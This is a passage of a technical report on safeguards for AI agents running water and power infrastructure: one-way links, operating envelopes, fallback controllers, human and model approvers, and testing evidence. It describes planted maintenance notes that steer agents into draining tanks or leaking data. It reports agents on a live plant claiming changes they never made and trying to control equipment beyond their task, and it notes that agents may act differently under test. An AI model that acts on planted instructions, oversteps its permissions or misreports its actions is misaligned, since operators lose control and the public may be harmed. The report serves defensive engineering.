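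Otsuka and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing the container from its content. A certificate can prove which program is running and that nobody has altered it, but not what the program will do next. In this case, the agent had only read a note, and nobody had altered the program.

A deceived agent might sincerely report that it is carrying out a maintenance instruction, so asking it to state its purpose with each request would not solve the problem. The joint guidance suggests having a second agent compare new tasks with policy. This could catch a crude attempt, but the same note might deceive the second agent too. The agencies also recommend cryptographic checks on task definitions. These could ensure that every agent in a chain receives the operator's original wording, including a condition such as keeping the hospital's tank above 3 metres, but they cannot make an agent obey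 it.

Narrow permissions still limit the damage. South and colleagues argue that a deceived agent remains bound by the rules on which resources it may use, so the planted note cannot make the agent touch the other six tanks or act after 18:00. In the worked example, though, the engineers set a maximum of 3.6 metres but forgot to set a minimum, so the agent can drain both tanks without exceeding its permissions.

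## Limits that hold whatever the agent does

If a device outside the agent had enforced a minimum level of 2 metres, tanks 4 and 5 would have kept most of their water no matter what the agent read in the maintenance note. Engineers have built such safeguards for decades, mostly to limit the damage from faulty equipment and human error.

### One-way links

The simplest safeguard is to give the agent no route into the plant. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners recommend sending out only the values or summaries that the AI system needs. When data cross into the business network, they advise one-way transfers through a staging area that staff can audit. A data diode enforces the direction in hardware. It can have a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so no change of settings can reverse the flow.

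An agent behind a data diode can read (A1) and recommend (A2). It can't send a set point, alter a limit or reach a protection relay, and neither can an outsider who takes it over. It can't query a controller either, so if it needs a reading that the plant doesn't already export, an engineer has to add it. This is slower, but it lets the engineer withhold network diagrams and logic drawings, which stay useful to an attacker for years.

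One-way links suit most plants because their traffic already flows mainly outward, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). CISA published the guidance in April with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State. It doesn't cover AI agents (its "agents" are monitoring programs on devices), but much of its advice applies to them. For example, it warns that removable media such as memory sticks are a significant way into isolated systems. A data diode would not stop an engineer from carrying an agent's draft of new controller logic into the plant on a memory stick and loading it unread.

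Acting (A3) needs a route in, which the broker can only narrow. The April guidance recommends separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller, so an agent could write the set point of one tank and nothing else. The operating envelope determines whether the value it writes is safe.

### Three limits on a chlorine dose

An operating envelope needs all three limits, on value, rate of change and total change, because any one alone would still allow some unsafe changes. Suppose an agent adjusts the set point for chlorine in a town's drinking water, measured in milligrams per litre (mg/L). The figures are illustrative, not a recommendation for treating water.

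| Limit | In the example | What a faulty agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.0 to 2.0 mg/L | Jump from 1.0 to 2.0 at once |
| Rate of change | At most 0.1 mg/L an hour | Go from 1.0 to 2.0 in ten hours |
| Cumulative change | At most 0.3 mg/L in any 24 hours | Go from 1.0 to 2.0 in 73 hours |

The band has to be wide because the right dose varies, for instance with water temperature. A dose of 2.0 may be right in August but wrong in January, so an agent can stay inside the band and still set the wrong dose. With only the first two limits, an agent could move the dose across the whole band overnight without having a command rejected. The cumulative limit still allows that change, but gives staff three days instead of ten hours to notice it.

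The cumulative limit should count every change, up or down. If it counted only the net change, an agent could swing the dose back and forth all day and end with a count of zero. But an agent that has used up its 0.3 mg/L can't correct its own mistake, so an operator or a simple controller must be able to do it. All agents must also share one count for the chlorine system. If each of four agents had its own allowance of 0.3 mg/L, together they could cross the band in ten hours again.

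All three limits apply to the set point the agent sends, but the actual chlorine level in the water may differ from it. Suppose the chlorine sensor reads 0.6 mg/L too low. If the agent sends a set point of 1.5 mg/L, the dosing pump adds chlorine until the sensor reads 1.5, at which point the water contains 2.1. This is above the maximum, even though the envelope did not reject the agent's command.

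A second, independent sensor would reveal the error. It should preferably work on a different principle, because two identical sensors can go wrong in the same way. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues that in autonomous systems, using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces the failures that redundant parts share. The envelope can also compare the sensor's reading with the calculated dose. If the pump adds 4.2 grams of chlorine a minute to water flowing at 2,000 litres a minute, the dose is 2.1 mg/L. Some chlorine reacts with impurities, so the sensor should read a little less, but a reading of 1.5 mg/L is suspiciously low.

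Monitoring software could instead learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it. This is easier for a plant than for an agent because a plant changes little from year to year. The April guidance calls this approach highly effective but cautions that the learning period must include every way the plant operates. An engineer can check a fixed limit on paper, so the statistical method is better as an addition to the envelope than as a replacement.

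### A simple controller in reserve

Rejecting a command is often enough for a water tank, which can wait for hours. Other processes need continuous control, so something has to take over from the agent. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a design for this called the Simplex architecture. Its purpose was to let factories install new software without risking a stoppage. In one of the paper's anecdotes, a plant never adopted a successful process improvement because the last attempt to change its PLC code had shut the process down.

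In Simplex, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the process. A simple, well-understood controller takes over if the process comes too close to a dangerous state. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea with an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless a computer keeps balancing it. They invited the audience to put bugs into the control software and reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

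The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. According to *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), the plane's normal controller is sophisticated software written for the 777, and its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the plane within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

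Engineers now usually call such designs run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how one of them saved an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to detect the coming collision, and it would have done the same if the pilot had been awake but had made a mistake.

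The simple controller has to act before the process reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, the states currently within the limits, from the smaller safe set, the states from which a given controller can keep the system within the limits from then on.

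In the chlorine example, suppose the concentration can rise by 0.1 mg/L an hour and keeps rising for two hours after a correction, because water that has already received its dose is still on its way. The takeover point is the limit minus the rate times the delay:

2.0 − (0.1 × 2) = 1.8 mg/L

At the lower end, the same calculation gives 1.2, so the agent can use only the range from 1.2 to 1.8 mg/L. If the dose could change by 0.4 mg/L an hour, the upper takeover point would be 1.2 and the lower one 1.8, which would leave no range for the agent. A stricter rate limit therefore gives the agent a wider range.

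*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, divides such a system into parts. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones that use software, including machine learning, that hasn't passed aviation's usual checks. The last column applies the standard to the waterworks.

| Part | Job | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the work without being verified | The agent |
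| Input manager | Checks data before the other parts rely on them | Compares the chlorine sensor with the pump's output |
| Safety monitor | Decides which controller is in charge | Acts at 1.2 and 1.8 mg/L |
| Switch | Passes on the output of one controller only | Connects the agent or the PLC program to the dosing pump |
| Recovery function | Keeps the process in a safe state | A PLC program that holds 1.5 mg/L |

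Everything except the agent needs rigorous verification. The monitor may hand control back once the complex function behaves acceptably again. For an AI agent, a person should decide when to hand control back, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction may still have it in its context and act on it again.

Run-time assurance suits AI agents because engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when somebody replaces the agent's model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a Simplex design for systems that include foundation models, since completely verifying realistic ones is not yet feasible. However, most of the practical evidence comes from aircraft and other machines whose motion engineers can describe with equations. Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantee fails if the real system differs significantly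 from the mathematical model of it, and they don't regard run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

The simple backup controller and the switch can fail too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller beforehand by checking its commands while it runs. In simulations, this method kept groups of F-16s from colliding even when the neural networks flying them gave unsafe commands. A waterworks has less need for this method because it probably already has a PLC program that has controlled the dose for years.

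The approach also needs a safe state that engineers can define and measure. The rule "at least one pump must be available" is easy to check, and it would stop an agent from taking both pumps out of service. Nobody can write a similar rule to check whether a maintenance plan is sensible.

### Keeping protection functions separate

A protection function has to work when the agent, the envelope and the simple controller have all failed. Sha requires that faults in the complex part of a system cannot corrupt the simple part. The protection function must therefore share no credentials, network path or sensor with the AI agent.

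If one engineering login opens both the PLC and the safety controller, an agent working in that engineer's session can switch off the protection. Separate logins help little if both devices sit behind the same gateway, because an agent that controls the gateway may be able to command both, as in Booz Allen's test. The April guidance therefore recommends separating control systems from safety systems on the network. The agent can still receive a protection relay's status over a one-way link.

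A cut-off can protect much less if it shares a sensor with the controller. Suppose the controller tries to overfill a tank once a year, and a separate float switch fails to act one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows about once in 100 years. If the owner replaces the float switch with a cut-off that uses the controller's own depth sensor, and this sensor sticks at a low reading once in ten years, the tank will overflow at least once in ten years. A more reliable cut-off would not help, because the stuck sensor would never give the high reading that triggers it.

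### Cutting the agent off

T3 requires that an operator be able to revoke an agent's access immediately. The broker has to cut off the access, because an agent that has gone wrong may not obey an instruction to stop. Sha and colleagues similarly route all of the application's communication with the rest of the system through the safety unit in Simplex, so that the unit can lock the application in a safe state.

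Revoking an agent's access does not undo the commands it has already sent. A set point that the agent sent an hour ago stays in the PLC, so the fallback has to load its own set point.

An agent may also be halfway through a task when an operator interrupts it. Suppose it is switching from pump 1 to pump 2 so that a technician can service pump 1. It stops pump 1, but the operator notices something odd and cuts it off before it starts pump 2. Now neither pump is running, and the tank that serves the hospital begins to empty. The operator acted reasonably, but the agent had chosen an unsafe order. If the broker rejects any step that would leave no pump running, the agent has to start pump 2 first, and the operator can safely interrupt it at any point.

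Stopping the equipment can do more harm than stopping only the agent. A pump that is about to overfill a tank can safely be switched off for a few hours, but switching off a chlorine pump while water continues to flow sends untreated water to the town. The agent's stop button should therefore leave the chlorine pump running and hand control of it to the simple controller.

According to the April guidance, isolating a plant during a cyberattack can likewise cause a safety incident. CISA and the other agencies advise security teams to agree with operators on what can keep running in isolation, and for how long. They suggest shutting down a process if an intruder has reached its safety network, but perhaps continuing if the intruder has reached only a disconnected engineering workstation. Operators could plan for a misbehaving agent in the same way, by deciding beforehand who may cut it off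 and which faults justify stopping the process as well.

Even a correct handover from the agent to a fallback controller can disturb the process. Sha and colleagues warn that a new controller may cause unwanted swings if it takes over with no information about the current state. They suggest first running it alongside the old one, with its output disconnected, until that output settles. There is no time for this in an emergency, so the fallback controller should always run alongside the agent.

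Access controls must not stop operators from taking over. If the service that checks permissions fails, the agent should be denied access, but operators still need a way in. The April guidance calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests special accounts that expire quickly and leave a detailed record. An agent should never have credentials for these accounts.

### When the fallback is a person

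Some fallbacks depend on staff who can run the process by hand. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. Reliable agents make this worse because staff take over less often. If an agent fails once a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew runs the plant by hand about once in five years. Adding an annual drill for whichever crew is on duty would still leave each crew running it by hand only once every two or three years. Every crew needs its own drills, including practice in checking the agent's figures against other sensors or by sight and sound, as the December 2025 guidance suggests.

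Conventional automation demands less skill than manual control, but it may no longer be able to run the plant in the state the agent leaves it. An agent that predicts demand well might save money by keeping the hospital's tank at 2 metres instead of 3. If the water falls by half a metre an hour and a crew needs five hours to restore the supply by hand, a tank at 2 metres would run dry an hour before they finished, while 3 metres would last long enough. The operating envelope should therefore keep the tank high enough for the crew to restore the supply in time, even if the agent could safely run it lower.

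## Human approval and its limits

An operating envelope can reject a dangerous value, but it doesn't check whether a permitted command makes sense on a particular day. Opening an approved breaker may be routine on most days but cut off a hospital whose backup line is under repair. People can catch such mistakes, so T4 requires two people to approve each action. How many they catch depends on what they can see, how long they have and how many requests they have already approved that day.

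### Approval, interruption and later review

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend human control at several points in an agent's work. People can approve an action beforehand, watch the agent and interrupt it, or audit its actions afterwards and reverse them.

Only approval stops a wrong action before it has any effect, but it makes the agent wait. Interruption lets the agent keep working, but it suits slow processes because the operator needs time to notice a problem. If an agent sends a command every ten seconds and the operator takes a minute to notice an error, six commands have already gone out. Later review causes no delay, but it comes too late for anything irreversible and takes a lot of staff time. If an agent takes 450 actions a day, reviewing a tenth of them at two minutes each takes an hour and a half. A random sample of that size would miss about nine in ten wrong actions, so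 the reviewer should start with the actions that have the largest effects.

People tend to rely less on approving each step as they get used to an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, some of them with Claude Code, its coding agent. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. That may be sensible for software, where a programmer can usually restore the previous version. A grid operator who did the same might interrupt the agent too late to prevent a blackout.

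### What an approver needs to see

Suppose the pumping agent asks to raise a tank's set point, and the operator's screen shows only the tank's number, the new value and a button. She can press the button, but she has nothing to base a decision on. She needs to know:

- the exact change, from 3 metres to 3.5 until 18:00
- its predicted effect, which is that the tank will reach 3.5 metres in two and a half hours and stay 0.3 metres below the safe limit
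- the present depth, read from a gauge and not reported by the agent
- how long she has to decide, say 40 minutes before it is too late to fill the tank for the evening.

The separate gauge is easy to leave out, but an agent that has misread the depth can propose a change that looks perfectly sensible.

Sometimes a human approver also needs the history of the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A planted note leads the agent to copy the detailed rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. Only the earlier steps show that the user had forbidden sending what the file contains.

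The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restrictions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
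| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, and with only 20 people per screen, the difference between them could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and refused one in seven legitimate ones. Trained operators might do better than volunteers from social media. But half the requests in this experiment were unsafe. An operator may see hundreds of legitimate requests in a row, and people look less carefully for something they rarely find.

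### How many requests people can handle

Suppose agents make 60 requests an hour and each takes two minutes to check. That is 120 minutes of work an hour, which takes up all of two approvers' time. If one of them takes a ten-minute break, five requests pile up, and the backlog never clears because neither approver has spare time. Bursts of requests also create a lasting backlog, since approvers can't work ahead when it's quiet.

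A third approver reduces each person's load to 40 minutes an hour. If requests arrive at random and checking times vary widely around two minutes, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of just under a minute. At T4, two people examine each action, so the same 60 requests would fully occupy four approvers and require a fifth.

Few control rooms have five people to spare for approvals, and asking operators to make fewer, larger decisions is a better remedy than having them check faster. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents but only 3% of its individual requests. Users may read plans more carefully, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

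At a waterworks, the operator could approve the day's pumping schedule once, and the broker could then reject any command that isn't in it. The broker's check is essential because even experienced developers have treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

### Processes that cannot wait

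In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision on the best screen took 33 seconds. An overloaded line that can last only 30 seconds would already have reached its limit, and a better screen would not solve the problem. CISA and its partners advise caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

When a process moves too fast for staff to approve each action, engineers have to approve the relay's rule or the agent's operating limits beforehand, and staff can only review the result. Adding an approval button that nobody has time to use would make matters worse, because managers might believe somebody was checking.

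Slower processes need a rule for when nobody answers an approval request. The request should lapse, and the fallback should hold the process steady. If silence counted as approval, a bad command would be most likely to get through when operators were busiest.

### Experiments with people overseeing agents

People often accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues trace concern about this to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Experiments with AI agents now give some idea of how large the problem is.

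Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic published the result to support a product that replaces most human approvals.

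Participants in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) did better, but still not well. Yan analysed data from 113 people without a software background who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those seven, or 32% excluding a call to the airport that almost everyone allowed. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

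A common explanation for such results is approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who reads five requests carefully with one who has clicked through 300 and approves a malicious one. The decline in Anthropic's study fits this explanation, but its testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. In Yan's experiment, another group saw only ten requests because a model had screened out the rest. The model forwarded all seven overreaching actions, yet these participants approved 46.1% of them. Asking people less often may be necessary, but it evidently doesn't make them careful.

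*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files in ordinary use and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. The reports can't show how often review works, because people rarely report the cases where it does.

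An attacker could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to Google DeepMind work in which researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. False alarms could wear reviewers down even without an attacker. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors from AI distract operators and may lead to further mistakes, though they give no figures.

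None of these experiments took place in a control room, where staff know the plant and the consequences of a mistake. An infrastructure operator could test its own approvers much as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a bad request that the broker will not carry out.

### How many wrong actions get through

Suppose agents take 450 actions a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, which makes 0.45 wrong actions a day. If approvers catch 80% of them, 0.09 a day get through, or about one every 11 days. The error rate and the catch rate are both assumptions, and the experiments suggest that 80% is optimistic.

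| Catch rate | Source of the rate | One wrong action gets through every |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Assumption | 11 days |
| 76% | Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 9 days |
| 60% | Yan, approval of every action | 5.5 days |
| 45% | Hossain and colleagues, short description | 4 days |
| 14% | Anthropic's testers | 2.6 days |

The tasks differed too much for the table to serve as a forecast, but it does show that approval alone would be a weak defence for an H4 system. Even at 80%, 33 wrong commands a year would reach the equipment. Most might be harmless, but the envelope and the protection functions have to stop the rest.

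### Two people

If two people each catch 80% of wrong actions and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. One wrong action then gets through every 56 days, instead of every 11 days with one person.

Two approvers' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose each approver misses 20 wrong requests in 100, and both miss ten of the same requests because their screens show the same faulty reading. They both miss about one more by chance. In total, 11 in 100 wrong requests get past both approvers, and one wrong action gets through every 20 days.

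The second approver may also trust the first. Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. A colleague's approval probably has a similar effect. The two approvers should therefore decide without seeing each other's answer, and should preferably read different instruments. None of the experiments above tested pairs of approvers, so T4's requirement for a second approver rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

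### A second AI model as approver

A model can check every command in seconds, and fatigue doesn't affect its performance. Anthropic's model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company's testers saw, and its block rate stayed the same throughout the session. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have added very little, because they refused only six commands that the model had allowed.

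According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue the checking model into a bad decision, and text planted in those documents doesn't reach it directly.

Claude Code's auto mode does worse when the danger is less obvious. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. Usually it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test with 128 ambiguous scenarios in which 81% of the risky actions got through, many of them as file edits that the model never checks. A wrong set point inside the envelope is more like these ambiguous cases than like an obviously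 destructive command. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

The share of wrong actions stopped depends on how an operator combines the model with a human reviewer. Suppose the model catches 83% of wrong actions, the person catches 80%, and their mistakes are independent. If the person sees only what the model flags, a wrong action is stopped only when both catch it, which happens 66% of the time. If both must approve every action, a wrong action gets through only when both miss it, so together they stop 97%. The first arrangement saves far more work, though. Anthropic's model wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions, so at 450 actions a day the person would see about two requests instead of 450, with roughly five false alarms for each real error.

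Assuming that errors are independent is even riskier for two models than for two people, because developers train many models on much the same text with similar methods. If a manual gives a tank's maximum depth as 12 without saying the unit is feet, both models may read it as metres. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

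*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Developers have since replaced many of these models, but if the trend holds, their successors' mistakes will be harder for another model to catch.

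Using the agent's own model as the checker is even riskier. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. Using a different model helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models.

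Giving a checking model new evidence may help more than using a different model. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model can find its own earlier errors if it concentrates on one claim and looks up a source or repeats a calculation. A checking model at the waterworks should therefore read the depth gauge itself and look up the tank's dimensions in the engineers' records. It can be allowed to refuse any request, but its approval should not replace a person's under T4.

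## Evidence needed to give an agent more access

Even with every safeguard from T1 to T4 in place, an operator may not know whether a particular agent is good enough to adjust a pump. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended increasing an agent's autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". The May guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners also advises withdrawing access after failures. CISA and its partners advise moving an AI system into production only after "sufficient testing" elsewhere. None of these agencies specifies how much evidence is enough.

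### From a simulator to the plant

CISA and its partners suggest starting on infrastructure built for testing, where simple tests allow quick corrections. They then suggest moving to more realistic equipment, including hardware in the loop (a real controller connected to a simulated process). The table adds shadow running, in which the agent reads live data but its commands go to a file instead of the plant. The example is an agent that will adjust the set point of a town's water tank.

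| Stage | What the agent can change | What it has to show before it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A computer model of the waterworks | It keeps the tank within limits on ordinary days and during faults, such as a stuck gauge or a burst main |
| Test equipment | A spare PLC connected to a simulated tank | The broker, envelope and cut-off work with real hardware, and the agent copes with late or missing replies |
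| Shadow running | Nothing | Engineers judge its proposals to be as safe as the operators' own commands |
| Limited live action | The set point, between 2.9 and 3.1 metres | The water level responds as predicted, the envelope rarely rejects a command, and staff have practised taking over |

A simulator can test the agent on a burst main at any time, which may not happen at the real plant for years, but it includes only the faults its programmers thought of. Shadow running also exposes the agent to the untidy parts of real work, such as half-finished maintenance notes, and requires only read access (A1). Operators should not see the agent's proposals during this stage, because they might follow them, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the proposals were good.

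Shadow running also can't show how the agent handles the results of its own commands. If the agent proposes a tank level of 3.5 metres at noon and the operator keeps it at 3, the agent spends the afternoon responding to the operator's level. Only live operation can test this, so the agent's first live limits should be narrow enough that a mistake does little harm.

### Tests on simulated grids

Language-model agents already do well on some simulated grid problems. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 46 cases on each of two grids. In every case, the grid had too little voltage support for its demand, so the usual calculation of power flows found no solution. In a real grid, this shortage can cause voltage collapse. The models could change generators' voltage settings, switch support devices and adjust transformers.

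On the smaller grid, with 89 connection points, five of the seven models solved all 46 cases when they could try each step on the simulator. Without that feedback, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 38 and Claude Opus 5 only 22. Conventional software contributed to the models' success, because one of the tools tests up to 12 possible steps and ranks them by how much each helps.

The scores also leave out an important limit. Mansutti and colleagues counted a case as solved even if the voltage at some points stayed outside the normal band, and measured those deviations separately. They ran each combination of model, set-up and case once. The test included only cases that a search had already shown to be solvable, whereas a control room has no assurance that a problem can be solved.

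*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) reports weaker results for GridDebugAgent, which tries to repair grids that exceed their operating limits. It fully repaired 17 of 39 scenarios and cut total violations from 497 to 237. Its repair rate fell from 61.5% on a grid with 14 connection points to 23.1% on one with 57, because it ran out of steps on larger grids. These results don't conflict with those from RestoreBench, since the task and tools differ. Both grids are far smaller than a regional network.

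*Grid-Agent* (2025), which describes an earlier system, concludes from experiments on standard test networks that sandboxed trials and automatic rollback make the system "suitable for critical infrastructure applications". That conclusion goes far beyond what such tests can support. Rollback can restore a setting, but it cannot undo the effects of a blackout.

Some designers keep using the simulator after the agent has started work. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), every change the model proposes must run safely in simulation before it reaches the machine. The system in *From Detection to Action* (2026) hands control to the plant's safety system if its agents find no safe plan in time. These checks are only as good as the simulator. If its pipe diameter is wrong, for example, the checks will pass the wrong flow every time.

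### Fourteen runs on a real plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change set points on a working South Korean air-handling plant of the kind that supplies very dry air to industry. The agents had to bring either the humidity or the temperature of a test chamber into a target band, and succeeded in 12 of 14 runs.

A separate safety layer checked every command against a list of permitted set points and limits on value, step and cumulative change. It refused 25 of 61 commands. The researchers had not told the agents which set point they could use and let them learn it from the refusals, so the 41% refusal rate is not an error rate. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water set point, which, according to the plant's documentation, should be adjusted together with the supply air. Knowing the plant well can therefore lead an agent to try to control more equipment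 than its task allows.

The agents' reports were less reliable than their control of the chamber. In at least four runs, they reported changes they had not made. One agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, citing readings that supposedly confirmed four of them. When it saw that the set point had not moved, it attributed the difference to the plant.

Evidence for wider access should come from the controller's records and independent gauges. Grid researchers take the same precaution. The tests of GridDebugAgent rerun the power-flow calculation after each repair, and *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden evaluator that recalculates the physical result instead of relying on the agent's report.

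### How many trials are enough

If an agent fails in a fraction p of its trials, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When this chance is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

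Microsoft's access system blocked all 47 attempts to gain extra privileges that Malik and colleagues detected. With 47 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the share the system lets through is about 3/47, or 6%. A system that let through one attempt in 16 would still have about a one in 20 chance of blocking all 47. The perfect scores of 46 out of 46 in RestoreBench are consistent with a similar failure rate.

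The next table assumes an agent that sends ten commands a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Time to collect them | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 6% | 5 days | About 230 |
| 300 | 1% | 1 month | About 37 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 months | About 4 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 8 years | About one every 3 years |

After one failure, the operator can still show a failure rate below one in 10,000, but the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so this takes about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

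The rule also applies to time. To show that an agent fails less than once a year, an operator needs three years without a failure. The lowest rate that HSE accepts in a claim for a safety function is one failure per billion hours. To show a rate below that, testers would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Testing at a thousand identical plants at once would still take 342 years. Engineers who claim such a rate therefore have to argue from the design, which they can do for a simple relay but not yet for a language model.

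Independent layers reduce the number of trials needed. If an agent sends fewer than one unsafe command in 1,000, and the envelope misses fewer than one unsafe command in 1,000, then fewer than one command in a million will be unsafe and get through. Showing each rate takes 3,000 trials, compared with three million to show the combined rate directly. This reduction disappears if both layers rely on the same faulty gauge.

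Simulated trials are fairly cheap. In tests by Mansutti and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol working as a single agent on the smaller grid cost an average of $0.47 per case, so 30,000 cases would cost about $14,000. Finding 30,000 different cases that resemble real work is harder. Running the same 46 cases 650 times would show only how the model handles those 46.

### Why a clean record can mislead

The 3/n rule applies only if the trials resemble the agent's later work. Both of Joo and Kim's unsuccessful runs began on weekdays, after other researchers' experiments had left the chamber unusually warm. The target may have been impossible to reach on those days, but a schedule that avoided them could have produced 14 successes without testing the agent on warm starts.

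Tests on ordinary inputs can miss failures that an attacker would find. If one maintenance note in 10,000 would deceive the agent, a sample of 3,000 ordinary notes will probably not include it, but an attacker can keep trying until a note works and then reuse it. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in a simulated nuclear control room, where between 8.7% and 12.1% of adversarial sessions ended with the loss of a critical safety function. These rates apply only to the attacks tested, and a better attacker could succeed more often.

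An agent must build a new record of reliability each time its model changes. The four models tested by Lee and colleagues had similar overall failure rates but failed in different sessions. At least one model failed in a third of the 149 sessions, but all four never failed in the same session. An operator who replaced one model with another would therefore not have known where the new one was weak. CISA and its partners advise updating AI models regularly, which makes a long record hard to build. If a supplier changes the model every six months, an agent with ten commands a day completes about 1,800 trials per version, too few to show a failure rate below one in 1,000.

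Changing an agent's instructions can also change how often it makes mistakes. In Joo and Kim's tests on recorded data, adding a description of the plant to the prompt raised the share of trials in which models avoided the most tempting mistake from 60.5% to 80.2%. The operator should therefore treat the model, prompt and tools as one tested system and fix the version of each. After a change, replaying old cases in a simulator can quickly reveal new mistakes, but it doesn't replace new shadow running.

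An agent may behave differently during a test. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They recommend varying the test conditions, for example by testing with and without other agents present, and sampling several responses to the same prompt to reveal the full range of behaviour. Shadow running helps because it uses real data, but an agent might notice that its commands have no effect.

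### The safety case

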